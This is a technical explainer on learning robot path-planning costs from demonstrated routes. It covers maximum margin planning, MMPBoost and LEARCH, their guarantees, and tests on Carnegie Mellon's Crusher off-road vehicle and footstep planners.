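The existence of perfect weights is a strong assumption for human demonstrations, and the learner must know n and ‖w*‖ beforehand to set λ. The published formula also needs two corrections. Substituting this λ into the preceding line of the derivation gives twice the stated bound, which is harmless. More seriously, the theorem assumes that the features in each state have a norm of at most 1, which is too weak for the bound to hold. In the three-route example, every cell satisfies this assumption and the weights (0.1, 1.2) meet every margin, so the bound on the loss over a single round is 1.2, or 2.4 when doubled. But a learner that starts with equal weights picks C and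 has a loss of 3.

The proof requires a limit on the length of the subgradient, which depends on the difference between two plans' feature totals. If that difference can be as large as G, the bound grows by a factor of G. Ratliff and colleagues describe their guarantee as independent of the size of the policy, but this holds only if the feature totals don't grow with route length.

Their 2007 paper gives a bound that does not require perfect weights. For any fixed w*, the learner's total planning loss is at most the total hinge loss of w* plus the same term as before. In the long run, the learner's average planning loss is therefore at most the average hinge loss of the best weights. This guarantee can be weak when demonstrations are inconsistent.

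*Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) gives much stronger results for a perfect demonstrator, but it measures success differently, by how much worse the learner's choice is than the expert's under the expert's own weights. With d features, and with weights and feature totals scaled to a length of at most 1, its algorithm keeps the total shortfall below 13√d over any number of rounds. No learner can do better than a constant times √d. The algorithm also calls the planner once a round and learns from the difference between two plans' feature totals, but it records the directions it has already explored and takes longer steps in other directions. It deletes an entry from this record when its estimate has moved far from where it was when the entry was made.

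The shortfall measure does not depend on where a route goes. A path on the wrong side of a ravine has no shortfall if it earns the same reward as the demonstrated route under the expert's reward function, even though its planning loss may be hundreds of cells. The bound on shortfall therefore doesn't replace the 2006 bound for a robot that has to follow the demonstrated route.

A count of mistakes is closer to planning loss. Kitaoka (2026), in *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping*, assumes that the demonstrator's choice is always the unique optimum, and that some weights make it beat every alternative by at least a fixed amount on every problem. Under these assumptions, a learner that changes its weights only after mistakes makes only finitely many mistakes, even over an endless sequence of problems. For demonstrators who are not optimal, *Minimax-Optimal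 Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization* (2026) proves that, apart from a constant, the learner's shortfall relative to the demonstrated choices grows no faster than the square root of the total value the demonstrator gives up.

### New maps and approximate planners

A bound on past routes says nothing yet about the next one. Ratliff and colleagues proved in 2007 that if the T training examples are independent draws from one distribution, then with probability at least 1 − δ the expected loss on a new example is at most

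(average hinge loss during training) + √((2/T) ln(1/δ)).

The hinge loss here is the loss on each example just before the learner updates on it. The guarantee applies to the average of all the weight vectors from training, which may differ from the last one. The second term assumes losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and is 0.17 with 200 examples and δ = 0.05. Unlike most earlier bounds, this one has no term for the size of the output, so a larger grid doesn't by itself weaken it. But the bound assumes independent examples, and routes that one person draws on neighbouring pieces of the same map are hardly independent, so 200 of them may be equivalent to far fewer independent examples.

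Robots often use planners that return a good route instead of the best one. Ratliff and colleagues showed that if each subgradient is wrong by at most a fraction γ of the objective, the long-run bound on average loss rises only by a factor of 1/(1 − γ). They also showed that an approximate planner yields an approximate subgradient, but acknowledged that it isn't the kind the first result needs. The difficulty seems to be scale. On a route costing 500, a planner that is within 1% of the best cost can be wrong by 5, which may be more than the entire hinge loss. Training still worked well in the laser-labelling test, which used an approximate algorithm in place of an exact planner, despite the missing proof.

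### The 2006 route tests

The experiments in *Maximum Margin Planning* involved drawing routes on maps. Ratliff and colleagues normalised for route length and used the squared slack penalty, which made each example's step proportional to its violation.

For the first test, Ratliff and colleagues took a single satellite image, sorted its colours into five classes, and added smoothed copies so that each cell's features also reflected its surroundings. They then trained the planner twice, once on an example path that followed a road and once on a path that, according to their project page, quickly left the road for thick vegetation and approached the goal under cover. On a held-out part of the map, the first planner followed roads and the second kept to the trees.

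The result is striking because the method learned each behaviour from one example, and only the drawn path differed between the two. The test was easy, though, since a strong preference for one or two colours is enough to produce either behaviour. It therefore gives little evidence about whether the method can correctly weigh, say, a short climb against a long detour.

The second data set came from a laser scanner on a helicopter. The features were the mean and standard deviation of elevation, reflectance, hue and saturation in each cell, along with measures of local shape, again with smoothed copies. On held-out terrain, the learned routes often matched the teacher's. Where they differed, the learned routes still kept to roads and avoided buildings and grass.

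Ratliff and colleagues also trained a classifier on the same data to predict which neighbouring cell the teacher would enter next. Its inputs were the features used in the planner's cost function, plus the distance and direction to the goal. It predicted between 70% and 85% of moves correctly, but its routes were poor, as expected when errors add up along a route. They found it hard to design good features for the classifier, so a better-engineered one might have produced better routes.

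The other comparison is more informative because its setup favoured the rival method. A trainer marked regions of low, medium and high cost by hand, and a regression learned to predict those costs from the features. The trainer knew the planner well, had already seen the cost maps from maximum margin planning, and could retrain after seeing the results. The resulting map looked right, but the routes planned on it were significantly worse than those from maximum margin planning. A person can see that grass should cost more than road without knowing whether it should cost twice or five times as much.

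Apart from the classifier's accuracy, the evidence for these comparisons is pictures of typical routes and one graph. The graph shows the held-out loss of maximum margin planning falling below that of the hand-labelled costs as training proceeds, but the paper doesn't state how many routes the graph covers. The tests support learning costs through the planner over copying moves or labelling terrain. They don't show whether the margin itself was responsible, because Ratliff and colleagues didn't run Abbeel and Ng's feature matching on these maps.

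## Boosted cost functions: MMPBoost and LEARCH

Training a linear cost function can only reweight features that an engineer has already chosen. Suppose an aerial photograph gives each cell a brightness b between 0 and 1, with trees at 0.2, a dirt road at 0.5 and bare rock at 0.8. Under the cost w₁ + w₂b, the road's cost is always the average of the costs of trees and rock, so no weights can make it lower than both. Adding the feature (b − 0.5)² fixes this, but someone has to notice the problem and think of the feature, and the next site may need a different one.

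Ratliff and colleagues list feature selection among roboticists' most common complaints about machine learning. The guarantees for linear training don't address this problem, because they compare the learner with the best available weights, which may still produce bad routes. Kernels, which implicitly give a linear method a very large set of nonlinear features, were an existing option, but Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues warn in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning* that kernel versions can take extreme amounts of memory and computation. They instead used boosting, which builds a complicated function by adding up many simple ones, each trained to correct the errors of the sum so far.

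### Turning a planning error into labelled data

In 1999, Mason and colleagues and, separately, Friedman described boosting as gradient descent on a whole function instead of a list of weights. For a planner, this functional gradient is easy to work out. Let c(x) be the cost of a cell with feature vector x, with no assumption about the form of c. Now raise c(x) by a small amount ε at one particular x and leave it alone everywhere else. A plan that crosses n cells with those features becomes nε more expensive. The structured hinge loss is the demonstration's cost minus the lowest loss-augmented cost, so it changes by

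ε × (the demonstration's visits to x − the augmented plan's visits to x).

As in linear training, the learner should raise the cost of features that the augmented plan visits more often than the demonstration does, and lower the cost of those it visits less often.

This amounts to a labelled data set in which each feature vector on the augmented plan gets the label +1 (raise the cost) and each one on the demonstration gets −1 (lower it), weighted by visitation counts. In the three-route example with equal costs, the augmented planner returns route C, so the data set has three grass vectors labelled +1 and six road vectors labelled −1.

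The functional gradient is zero except for spikes at the visited feature vectors. Following it exactly would correct only cells whose features match a visited cell perfectly, and a new map may have no such cells. The learner therefore fits a simple function h, such as a small decision tree, to the labels, and h extends the corrections to similar terrain.

The best direction is the available function h with the largest Σⱼ aⱼyⱼh(xⱼ), where yⱼ is a label and aⱼ its weight. If h can only return +1 or −1, finding it is a weighted classification problem. If h can return any number, scaling it up would increase the sum without limit, so Ratliff and colleagues also use weighted least squares, which minimises Σⱼ aⱼ(yⱼ − h(xⱼ))². Expanding the square shows that this maximises the same sum minus ½Σⱼ aⱼh(xⱼ)², a penalty on large corrections.

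Overlapping routes reduce the corrections. If the planner had returned route B, two road vectors would have the label +1 and six would have the label −1. Least squares would then give road a correction of (2 − 6)/8 = −0.5, compared with +1 for grass.

### MMPBoost

MMPBoost, the 2006 algorithm, uses these fitted functions as new features for linear maximum margin planning. Each round has five steps:

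1. Fit linear weights to the current features and compute the loss-augmented cost maps.
2. Run the planner on those maps.
3. Label the feature vectors on the planned routes +1 and those on the demonstrations −1.
4. Train a classifier or regression tree on the labels.
5. Apply it to every cell of every training map, and add its output to the feature matrix as a new feature.

The next round refits all the weights, so it can reduce an earlier feature's influence if later features have made it redundant. The linear step also keeps the costs positive using the same projection as before.

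Ratliff and colleagues first tested MMPBoost on routes that a person had drawn on an overhead image. They deliberately used poor base features, consisting of the greyscale image, five blurred copies of it and a constant. Linear training on these features produced an almost uniform cost map, so the planned route went straight to the goal. MMPBoost, using regression trees with ten leaves, matched the human routes well on a held-out image of a similar area. The first feature it learned mostly detected roads, although nobody had labelled any. MMPBoost also did better than linear training with extra features that people had designed for this imagery, which is stronger evidence for the method than beating linear training on the poor features.

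In the second test, an experienced operator drove a large robot for several kilometres over difficult terrain. Ratliff and colleagues cut the drive into 301 short examples, each with the onboard sensors' map of the surrounding 10 metres and the path the robot took across it. They started with the features of the robot's existing cost system, which engineers had tuned over weeks of field tests, and used boosting with eight-leaf trees to add new ones. After a few rounds, the average loss was clearly below that of the engineered system. They mention no held-out examples for this test, so some of the advantage may come from training and evaluating on the same 301 paths.

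In the third test, the demonstrations came from a planner instead of a person. A footstep planner for a legged robot searches over individual foot placements, which is accurate but slow. A* searches faster with a good heuristic, an estimate of the remaining cost from each position to the goal. To get such a heuristic, Ratliff and colleagues ran the footstep planner on random terrain, recorded the paths of the robot's body, and used them as demonstrations for a simple two-dimensional planner. The footstep planner then used the simple planner's costs as its heuristic.

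They compared the learned heuristic with straight-line distance and with a two-dimensional planner whose costs an engineer had set. In the table, the speed-up is the average ratio of nodes searched, and extra cost is roughly the number of additional footsteps in the plan. Negative values mean the learned heuristic did better.

| Robot and search | Speed-up over straight line | Extra cost | Speed-up over engineered | Extra cost |
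|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biped, plain heuristic | 123 | 0.9 | 20 | −0.7 |
| Biped, heuristic inflated about 2.5 times | 10.6 | 9.8 | 11.3 | 2.6 |
| Biped, search by heuristic alone | 273 | −610 | 6.4 | 3.4 |
| Quadruped, heuristic inflated about 2.5 times | 2.2 | 3.7 | 3.5 | −4.3 |

The averages of 123 and 273 have standard deviations of 271 and 1,602, so much of the gain comes from a few terrains where the straight-line heuristic got stuck. The comparison with the engineered heuristic is more useful. On the biped, the plain learned heuristic searched about a twentieth as many nodes as the engineered one and found plans of about the same cost. When the heuristics were inflated, as is usual in practice, the learned one produced somewhat worse plans on the biped than the others did. Ratliff and colleagues attribute the quadruped's smaller gains to the larger role of orientation in its planning.

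*Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proposes a rival method, FIRL, and criticises MMPBoost for training its classifiers on only two paths, the demonstration and the current best plan. FIRL judges new features over the entire state space. The criticism is fair for a single round, since a feature that separates the two paths may have bad effects elsewhere. If those effects create a new low-cost path, though, the planner will find it in the next round and MMPBoost will label it +1. The paper leaves a thorough theoretical comparison to future work.

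### LEARCH corrects the log of the cost

MMPBoost was difficult to implement and converged slowly, mainly because every round included linear training. Without that step, nothing would keep costs positive, and enforcing positivity by projection is harder for a function than for a weight vector. LEARCH, described in full in *Learning to Search* (Ratliff et al., 2009), avoids this problem by learning the logarithm of the cost. For any function s(x), the cost c(x) = e^{s(x)} is positive, even on unseen maps.

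The algorithm takes a set of maps with demonstrations and loss fields, and runs for T rounds:

1. Set s to zero, so that every cell costs 1.
2. At the start of each round, create an empty data set.
3. For each map, compute e^{s(x)} for every cell, subtract the loss field, and find the cheapest plan.
4. Add the plan's feature vectors to the data set with the label +1 and the demonstration's with the label −1, weighted by visitation counts.
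5. After processing all the maps, fit a regressor or classifier h to the data set.
6. Replace s with s + αh, where α is the step size, and begin the next round.
7. After the last round, return e^{s} as the cost function.

Adding αh to the log multiplies the cost by e^{αh}. With α = 0.5 and a regressor that fits the labels exactly, training on the three routes goes as follows:

| Rounds | Road and grass costs | Costs of A, B, C | Augmented costs | Hinge loss |
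|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1 | 6, 4, 3 | 6, 2, 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.61, 1.65 | 3.6, 4.5, 4.9 | 3.6, 2.5, 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 0.37, 2.72 | 2.2, 6.2, 8.2 | 2.2, 4.2, 5.2 | 0 |

Linear training also needed two steps here, but its second step made the road cost negative and required a projection to correct it, which LEARCH does not need. In LEARCH's third round, the augmented planner returns the demonstration, so the +1 and −1 labels cancel and the costs stop changing.

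The exponential guarantees positive costs only before the loss is subtracted, so an implementation that plans with A* still needs a small loss field or a lower limit on the augmented costs during training.

### Why multiplication suits planning costs

Multiplicative updates already had a theory for ordinary weight vectors. Gradient descent chooses each new w by trading a lower value of the objective's linear approximation against squared distance from the old weights. Kivinen and Warmuth's exponentiated gradient method, from 1997, replaces the squared distance with

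Σⱼ (wⱼ log(wⱼ/vⱼ) − wⱼ + vⱼ),

where v is the old weight vector. If the jth entry of the gradient is uⱼ, setting the derivative to zero gives wⱼ = vⱼe^{−αuⱼ}. This method copes well with large numbers of irrelevant features, because it quickly raises a few important weights and shrinks the rest. Ratliff and colleagues carried the idea over to functions by analogy, without a formal derivation. They believe it suits robots because planning costs naturally have a very large range, from an open road to a cliff edge.

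A linear function has trouble covering such a range while staying positive. Suppose a feature z measures how much a cell stands out from its surroundings. It is 0 on open ground and 0.3 on a typical road, but reaches 1 at a few very bright spots. A linear cost w₀ − w₁z is positive at those spots only if w₁ is less than w₀. A road then costs more than 0.7w₀, so open ground costs less than 1.43 times as much as road. With the cost e^{−wz}, open ground costs e^{0.3w} times as much as road, and increasing w can make that ratio as large as the demonstrations require.

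### What the descent theorem proves

Ratliff and colleagues proved that the multiplicative update points downhill. Let g(x) be the functional gradient, and suppose the learner could apply it exactly, multiplying each cost by e^{−αg(x)}. The cost then changes by

v(x) = c(x)(e^{−αg(x)} − 1).

Since c(x) is positive, v(x) has the opposite sign to g(x) wherever g(x) is nonzero. The integral of −g(x)v(x) is therefore positive unless the gradient is zero everywhere. Ratliff and colleagues conclude from this that some range of step sizes always lowers the objective.

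LEARCH approximates the gradient. With a finite set of routes, the gradient is a set of spikes, so the algorithm follows the fitted function h instead. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a tree or a neural network will fit well enough for the step to lower the objective, and it doesn't give a convergence rate. As in linear training, the corners in the hinge loss can also make a step raise the objective. Ratliff and colleagues leave open when the algorithm should outperform its competitors.

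The hinge loss is convex in the cost c but not in its log s. This would be harmless if s could be any function, because every local minimum over s would also be a local minimum over positive costs, and therefore a global one. But a learner restricted to simple functions, such as linear ones, doesn't have this guarantee and can in principle settle on a poor solution.

### Early stopping in place of a penalty

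LEARCH limits the complexity of the cost function through the number of boosting rounds, rather than through a penalty on large weights like the linear objective's (λ/2)‖w‖². Rosset and colleagues had already argued that limiting the number of rounds has this effect in boosting generally.

If every correction lies between −1 and +1, then after T rounds with step α all costs lie between e^{−αT} and e^{αT}. With α = 0.5, the range is 0.37 to 2.72 after two rounds and 0.007 to 148 after ten. Stopping early therefore rules out extreme costs, much as a penalty on large weights does. A heavily restricted regressor adds little complexity in each round, so the learner can run longer before it overfits. Held-out routes can be used to choose when to stop.

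### The log-linear variant and feature scale

The simplest regressor is a linear one, h(x) = uᵀx. A sum of linear functions is still linear, so the final cost is e^{wᵀx}, and the learner has to store only one weight vector however many rounds it runs. The least-squares fit has an exact solution. Let d = Σᵢ Fᵢ(μᵢ − μᵢ*) be the demonstrations' feature totals minus those of the augmented plans, and let

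M = Σᵢ Fᵢ diag(μᵢ + μᵢ*) Fᵢᵀ.

The best correction maximises −uᵀd − ½uᵀMu, so it is u = −M⁻¹d, and the update is

w ← w − αM⁻¹d.

Linear maximum margin planning also moves along −d, but without multiplying by M⁻¹. In the three-route example, d is (6, −3) and M is a diagonal matrix with entries 6 and 3, so the correction −M⁻¹d is (−1, 1), as in the table.

The inverse of the whitening matrix M compensates for differences in the scale of the features and for correlations between them. Without it, the effect of a gradient step depends on the features' units. For example, recording slope height in centimetres instead of metres multiplies that feature by 100. The corresponding entry of d also grows by a factor of 100, so an ordinary gradient step changes the weight 100 times as much. Because the feature it multiplies is also 100 times larger, the effect on the cost is 10,000 times as large. With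 whitening, the corresponding entry of M grows by a factor of 10,000, so the weight changes by one hundredth as much as it would in metres, and the effect on the cost stays the same.

Neu and Szepesvári discussed this sensitivity to scale in 2007, and Ratliff and colleagues acknowledge that it affected their original linear method and other margin-based methods. The penalty on ‖w‖² makes it worse, because a feature with a large range needs only a tiny weight and so incurs almost no penalty. LEARCH drops the penalty and whitens the gradient. This removes the sensitivity completely only if M is invertible, which it is not when, for example, two features are always proportional. The usual fix, adding a small constant to the diagonal, brings back some dependence on units.

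Ratliff and colleagues compared log-linear LEARCH with linear training on another greyscale image and its blurred copies. On a held-out region, the best linear cost function had such a narrow range that the planner simply minimised distance. Within 6 rounds, the log-linear version learned a cost map that reproduced the expert's behaviour. Within 20 rounds, it reached a substantially better value of the training objective than linear training did in 300.

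That comparison changes several things at once, since the linear learner used neither the exponential nor whitening, and had to project its weights. A second test comes closer to isolating the effect of the exponential, because it trained both cost functions by boosting and replaced the linear learner's projection with a simple lower limit on costs. It also used richer features, including colour classes, texture and several spectral bands. Log-linear LEARCH still had a significantly lower loss on the validation routes.

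The exponential can't replace a missing feature. With brightness as the only feature, e^{w₁ + w₂b} either rises or falls steadily with b, so no weights can give the dirt road from the first example a lower cost than both trees and rock. The blurred copies help because the difference between a cell and its blurred surroundings can pick out a bright strip. If no such combination of features exists, the learner needs a nonlinear regressor.

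### Choosing a regressor

Complex regressors can represent more cost functions, but they overfit more easily. When Ratliff and colleagues tried several regressors on overhead terrain data, neural networks and regression trees often fitted the training routes better than linear regressors but did worse on validation routes. Complex regressors are also slower to use, because the robot must evaluate the trees or networks from every round for each cell, whereas linear corrections merge into one weight vector.

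The best overall performance came from a compromise that borrows from MMPBoost. The learner makes linear corrections until progress stops, then fits a single regression tree. It uses the tree's output as a new feature instead of adding it directly to the log-cost, and later linear corrections adjust that feature's weight. The result is a mostly linear function with a few exceptions. Ratliff and colleagues note that engineers tended to write functions like this by hand. For a walking robot's footsteps, they used small neural networks, typically averaging several to make the result less erratic.

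Unequal route lengths can also bias the regressor. A winding demonstration produces more −1 labels than the planned route produces +1 labels, so a regressor that can't distinguish the terrain on the two routes lowers the cost everywhere. For the overhead maps, Ratliff and colleagues balanced the two sets of labels and accepted any route within a narrow corridor around the drawn one as the demonstration.

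### Planners that average or interpolate costs

The labels depend on correct visitation counts, which must match how the robot's planner computes cost. Many planners account for the vehicle's width by averaging the costs in a window around each position. With a 3 by 3 window, each of the nine cells contributes a ninth of the cost of a position on the route, so the learner must add a ninth of a visit to each cell. Counting only the central cell would put the correction in the wrong place, for instance by ignoring a rock that the robot's wheels would hit.

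Some planners instead use the highest cost in the window. The learner can still assign the visit to the cell with that cost, but which cell that is now depends on the costs, and the objective is no longer convex even in c.

Interpolating planners, such as Field D*, let a route cross cells at any angle instead of moving from centre to centre. The distance travelled through a cell can be anything up to √2 cell widths, so the cell's visitation count must be proportional to that distance.

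### Deep LEARCH

The methods so far compute a cell's cost only from that cell's own feature vector, so engineers had to add blurred copies of each map to describe the surroundings. A convolutional neural network computes its output at each cell from a whole neighbourhood and can learn which patterns matter. Mainprice and colleagues used one as the regressor in *Functional manifold projections in Deep-LEARCH*, a 2016 workshop paper.

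*Long-Term Motion Prediction in Traffic* (Hengel, 2020) describes and tests an implementation. For each training map, the program starts with a grid of zeros, adds 1 to every cell on each loss-augmented plan, and subtracts 1 from every cell on each demonstration. A network learns to predict this grid of corrections from a map of the obstacles. The program then multiplies each cell's cost by e^{αh}, where h is the network's output for that cell, and plans again.

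Most cells in the correction grid are zero, because only those on a route get a label. Hengel suspected that such sparse targets might slow learning. He built a variant that replaces the single planned route with a randomised planner's expected visits to each cell, an approach borrowed from maximum entropy IRL. On simulated grids of 28 by 28 cells with up to three round obstacles, Deep LEARCH with the original sparse targets did better than both this variant and a maximum entropy method with the same kind of network. Its lead was largest with 200 training maps and smaller with 800.

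The variant also did better than the maximum entropy method, and Hengel credits this to loss augmentation, which only the variant used. That would be some evidence that the margin itself helps, which the 2006 route tests could not show. But the variant also computed expected visits separately for each demonstration, while the maximum entropy method pooled them, so the margin may not explain the whole difference. The cost maps were imprecise even though the demonstrations were perfect, having been computed by Dijkstra's algorithm on the true costs. In one example, Deep LEARCH found only one of three obstacles. On real roads, *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* reports that the deep version matched drivers' routes about as often as the linear one.

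## Crusher's overhead maps: costs learned from routes drawn on satellite images

From 2006 to 2008, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used maximum margin planning, and then LEARCH, to prepare maps for Crusher, a six-wheel-drive unmanned off-road vehicle weighing about 6 tonnes. The university's National Robotics Engineering Center built it for the UPI programme. According to Watzman and Spice, the US Army and the defence research agency DARPA had spent $35 million on UPI by 2006. The Center's *Crusher* brochure lists a top speed of 26 miles an hour (42 km/h) and the ability to climb a 40-degree slope or a step over 4 feet (1.2 m) high.

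A vehicle like Crusher can drive over most of what it meets, so its software can't simply divide the ground into passable and impassable. *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain* (Silver, Bagnell and Stentz, 2010) gives the example of deciding how far to push through dense vegetation to avoid a small ditch.

Crusher's waypoints lay 0.2 to 2 km apart (Bagnell, Bradley and colleagues, 2010, *Learning for Autonomous Navigation*), but its lasers and cameras covered at most the nearest 60 m, so most of the way to the next waypoint was out of range. In one test without a map, the vehicle made several poor choices and had to backtrack. To avoid this, the team prepared a cost map of the whole site in advance from satellite or aerial images, elevation data and sometimes laser scans from aircraft. During a drive, the software merged costs from the onboard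 sensors into this map and replanned all the way to the goal using Field D*, which Ferguson and Stentz (2005) designed for replanning on a grid of costs.

At first, engineers made the overhead maps by hand. In *Experimental Analysis of Overhead Data Processing To Support Long Range Navigation* (2006), Silver, Sofman and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise types of terrain and used the shape of the ground to predict how well the vehicle could move over it. They tested the system over more than 50 km of autonomous driving. Engineers still had to choose a cost for each terrain class, and preparing a site took one or two days. To compare a map made from images alone with one that also used laser scans, for example, they had to tune each map separately.

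### Drawing the demonstrations

Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2008), in *High Performance Outdoor Navigation from Overhead Data using Imitation Learning*, learned the costs with LEARCH instead. A person drew the routes the vehicle should take between pairs of points on an aerial or satellite image of the site. This took one or two hours per site, and the same routes could train a cost function on any combination of data sources. The person needed a sense of how the vehicle should drive, but didn't need to understand the planner or the features.

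Drawn routes also made it easy to change the vehicle's priorities. Ratliff and colleagues show cost maps learned from three kinds of routes, drawn to be as short as possible, to keep to roads or to stay near trees. An engineer would otherwise have had to write a separate cost function for each.

The team used a smoothed loss field. If d is the distance from a planned cell to the nearest drawn cell, that cell's loss is

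1 − exp(−d²/σ²),

where σ sets how quickly the loss rises with distance. (The published formula lacks the minus sign inside the exponential, without which the loss would be negative.) For evaluation, the team averaged this over the cells of the planned route, so a route that follows the drawing exactly scores 0 and one that stays far away scores close to 1.

### Routes that no cost function can explain

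Many drawn routes are unachievable examples, meaning that no cost function available to the learner makes them optimal. Ratliff and colleagues found that people often draw routes a few per cent longer than necessary, for example by leaving more room around an obstacle than the planner needs, or by passing it on the left when the right is slightly shorter. Such a route is unachievable if the terrain is the same either way.

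Suppose a person draws a 12-cell route around a rock, over uniform grass, and the planner finds a 10-cell route. If grass costs c per cell, the drawn route costs 2c more than the planner's. LEARCH lowers the cost of grass because the drawn route crosses more of it. This reduces the cost of both routes in the same proportion, so the planner still returns the shorter one. The two routes would cost the same only if grass cost nothing, which the planner doesn't allow.

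The next round therefore lowers the cost of grass again. With the least-squares fit, the correction to the log of the cost is (10 − 12)/22, or about −0.09. At a step size of 0.5, the cost falls by about 4% in every round in which the planner returns the 10-cell route, and after 50 such rounds it is about a tenth of its starting value.

This can undo what the learner gains from better demonstrations. In the three-route example, the demonstration crosses six road cells, the planner's first route crosses three grass cells, and LEARCH gives grass a correction of +1. If the training set also contains the route around the rock, the planned routes visit grass 13 times and the demonstrated routes visit it 12 times. The correction shrinks to (13 − 12)/25 = 0.04, so the wasteful route almost cancels the evidence that grass should cost more than road.

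Silver and colleagues fix this by normalising the visitation counts, dividing the planned counts by their total and the demonstrated counts by theirs. At the rock, this gives 10/10 − 12/12 = 0, so the example no longer changes the cost of grass. In the combined training set, grass accounts for all of the planned visits but only 12 of the 18 demonstrated ones. Its correction becomes (1 − 0.67)/(1 + 0.67) = 0.2, five times as large as before. The planner still won't reproduce the wide detour around the rock, but that route now interferes less with learning from the others.

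Ratliff and colleagues illustrate the effect on real imagery with a drawn route that swings unnecessarily wide across grass. With ordinary counts, this route lowered the cost of grass so much that the planner failed to reproduce another, achievable route. With normalised counts, the planner reproduced the achievable route, and the cost of grass was about 12% higher.

Normalising changes the direction of each training step, so it might in principle make the hinge loss worse. Ratliff and colleagues rule this out for a slightly different version, which divides each vector of counts by its Euclidean length instead of its total. Let p be the planned counts and d the demonstrated ones, with one entry for each distinct feature vector, and let θ be the angle between them. The inner product of the original and normalised directions is

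(p − d)ᵀ(p/‖p‖ − d/‖d‖) = (‖p‖ + ‖d‖)(1 − cos θ).

This is positive unless the two sets of counts are proportional, so the normalised direction still points downhill.

Silver and colleagues state the same theorem for dividing counts by their totals, but it is false in that case. Their proof substitutes a condition that holds only when the counts are proportional. Suppose the planner crosses 7 cells of grass, while the demonstration crosses 10 cells of grass and 20 cells that each have different features. The original direction lowers the cost of grass, because the demonstration visits it three more times, but the normalised direction raises it, because grass makes up all of the plan and only a third of the demonstration. The inner product of the two directions is 3 × (−0.67) + 20 × 0.033, or about −1.3, so a small step in the normalised direction increases the hinge loss. Raising the cost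 of grass may well be the more sensible reading of that demonstration, but the step is no longer guaranteed to reduce the loss.

The Euclidean version also has a drawback, because it cancels the two routes around the rock only if the program pools cells with identical features. On a real map, 12 cells of grass have 12 slightly different feature vectors, each with a count of 1. The Euclidean length of these counts is √12, so after division they add up to 3.46, compared with 3.16 for the 10 planned cells. About half of the downward pull on the cost remains. Ratliff and colleagues report that the two versions performed similarly in practice.

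To check whether imperfect drawing was the problem, Silver and colleagues trained the learner on two sets of routes. A planner using a known cost function generated the first set, so every route was optimal under that function, and normalising made little difference. A person drew the second set, and normalising gave significantly better results on validation examples. More training routes helped in both cases, with diminishing returns on the planner's routes. This comparison supports the explanation well, because normalising helped only on the hand-drawn routes, which had the imperfections it was meant to correct.

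### Corridors around the drawn route

Normalising doesn't help with a route that is roughly the right length but touches the wrong cells. Suppose a person draws a 12-cell route around a wood, and the line crosses 11 cells of grass and clips one cell of trees. The direct way through the wood is 6 cells of trees, and a 12-cell route slightly further out stays entirely on grass. Let grass cost g and trees t. Even with no margins, the drawn route must satisfy two conditions:

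- To cost no more than the direct route, 11g + t ≤ 6t, so t ≥ 2.2g.
- To cost no more than the all-grass route, 11g + t ≤ 12g, so t ≤ g.

No positive costs satisfy both conditions. The person who drew the route clearly wanted to avoid the trees, but one carelessly drawn cell counts as evidence that trees are no worse than grass.

A corridor constraint treats the drawn route as approximate. It requires the lowest-cost route within a certain distance of the drawn one, rather than the drawn route itself, to cost no more than the alternatives. In the example, the all-grass route lies inside the corridor and takes the drawn route's place. It costs 12g, so the only remaining condition is 12g ≤ 6t, or t ≥ 2g.

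In each round, the learner now runs the planner twice on every map. The first run covers the whole loss-augmented map, as before, and its route supplies the +1 labels. The second uses the plain cost map with every cell outside the corridor closed, and its route supplies the −1 labels. The route inside the corridor can change as the costs change. The smoothed loss field has a related purpose, but it only reduces the margin by which the drawn route must beat a near copy, whereas the corridor allows the near copy to have a lower cost than the drawn route.

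In one of Silver and colleagues' tests, two drawn routes passed slightly too close to trees, which kept the learned cost of trees low and worsened the match to one of the routes. With corridors, the learned cost of trees was three times as high on average, and the planned routes improved.

With a corridor, the objective is no longer guaranteed to be convex, because convexity depends on the demonstration's cost being linear. That cost becomes a minimum over routes, so the objective is the difference between two concave functions and can have several local minima.

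This can make an early mistake permanent. If a corridor contains both a track and the ditch beside it, and the ditch happens to have a slightly lower cost in the first round, the learner takes the ditch as the demonstration and lowers its cost further. The ditch is then more likely to be chosen again in the next round. Ratliff and colleagues acknowledge that a single route can lead to a poor result, but with more than a few examples they found every local minimum they reached satisfactory. Other drawings that cross tracks and avoid ditches would usually correct the error.

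Silver and colleagues measured validation loss for corridors from 0 to 15 cells wide, comparing each planned route with the original drawing rather than a smoothed version. Narrow corridors reduced the loss, but the benefit disappeared with wide ones, because a wide enough corridor can include routes that the person deliberately avoided. Researchers can therefore use validation routes to choose the best width instead of guessing how carefully a person draws. Ratliff and colleagues also suggest corridors that narrow where precision matters, or separate corridors when two routes are equally good.

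### Tests against engineered maps

The main offline comparison used satellite imagery of a site of about 60 km² at 60 cm resolution, or roughly 170 million cells. Engineers had already made a cost map of the site for Crusher's field tests. A team member who wasn't directly involved in making overhead maps drew the validation routes. The average loss was 0.675 on the engineered map and 0.551 on the learned one.

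That is a reduction of 18%. Silver and colleagues give 23% because they divide the same difference by the learned map's loss instead of the engineered map's. Neither percentage shows how close the routes were in metres, because the paper does not give a value for the scale parameter σ. A loss of 0.55 could come from a route that stays 0.9σ from the drawn one throughout, or from one that follows it for almost half its length and then moves far away.

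A smaller test, on a 2 km² site, helps explain the source of the improvement. An expert spent 40 minutes labelling terrain for a classifier and 20 minutes choosing costs for its five outputs. Drawing routes took 12 minutes. Silver and colleagues then trained one cost function on the full set of features and another on only the five classifier outputs.

| Costs | Inputs | Expert's time | Validation loss |
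|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by hand | Five classifier outputs | 60 minutes | 0.56 |
| Learned | Five classifier outputs | 52 minutes | 0.52 |
| Learned | All features | 12 minutes | 0.43 |

Learning from the same five inputs used in hand tuning accounts for 0.04 of the total improvement of 0.13, and dropping the classifier accounts for the other 0.09. The classifier may separate two kinds of vegetation that affect the vehicle in the same way, and merge patches of ground that affect it differently. A person choosing costs by hand needs such classes because dozens of raw features are too many to weigh, but the learner can use the features directly. However, the test covers only one small site, and the hand tuning took 20 minutes, far less than engineers usually spent.

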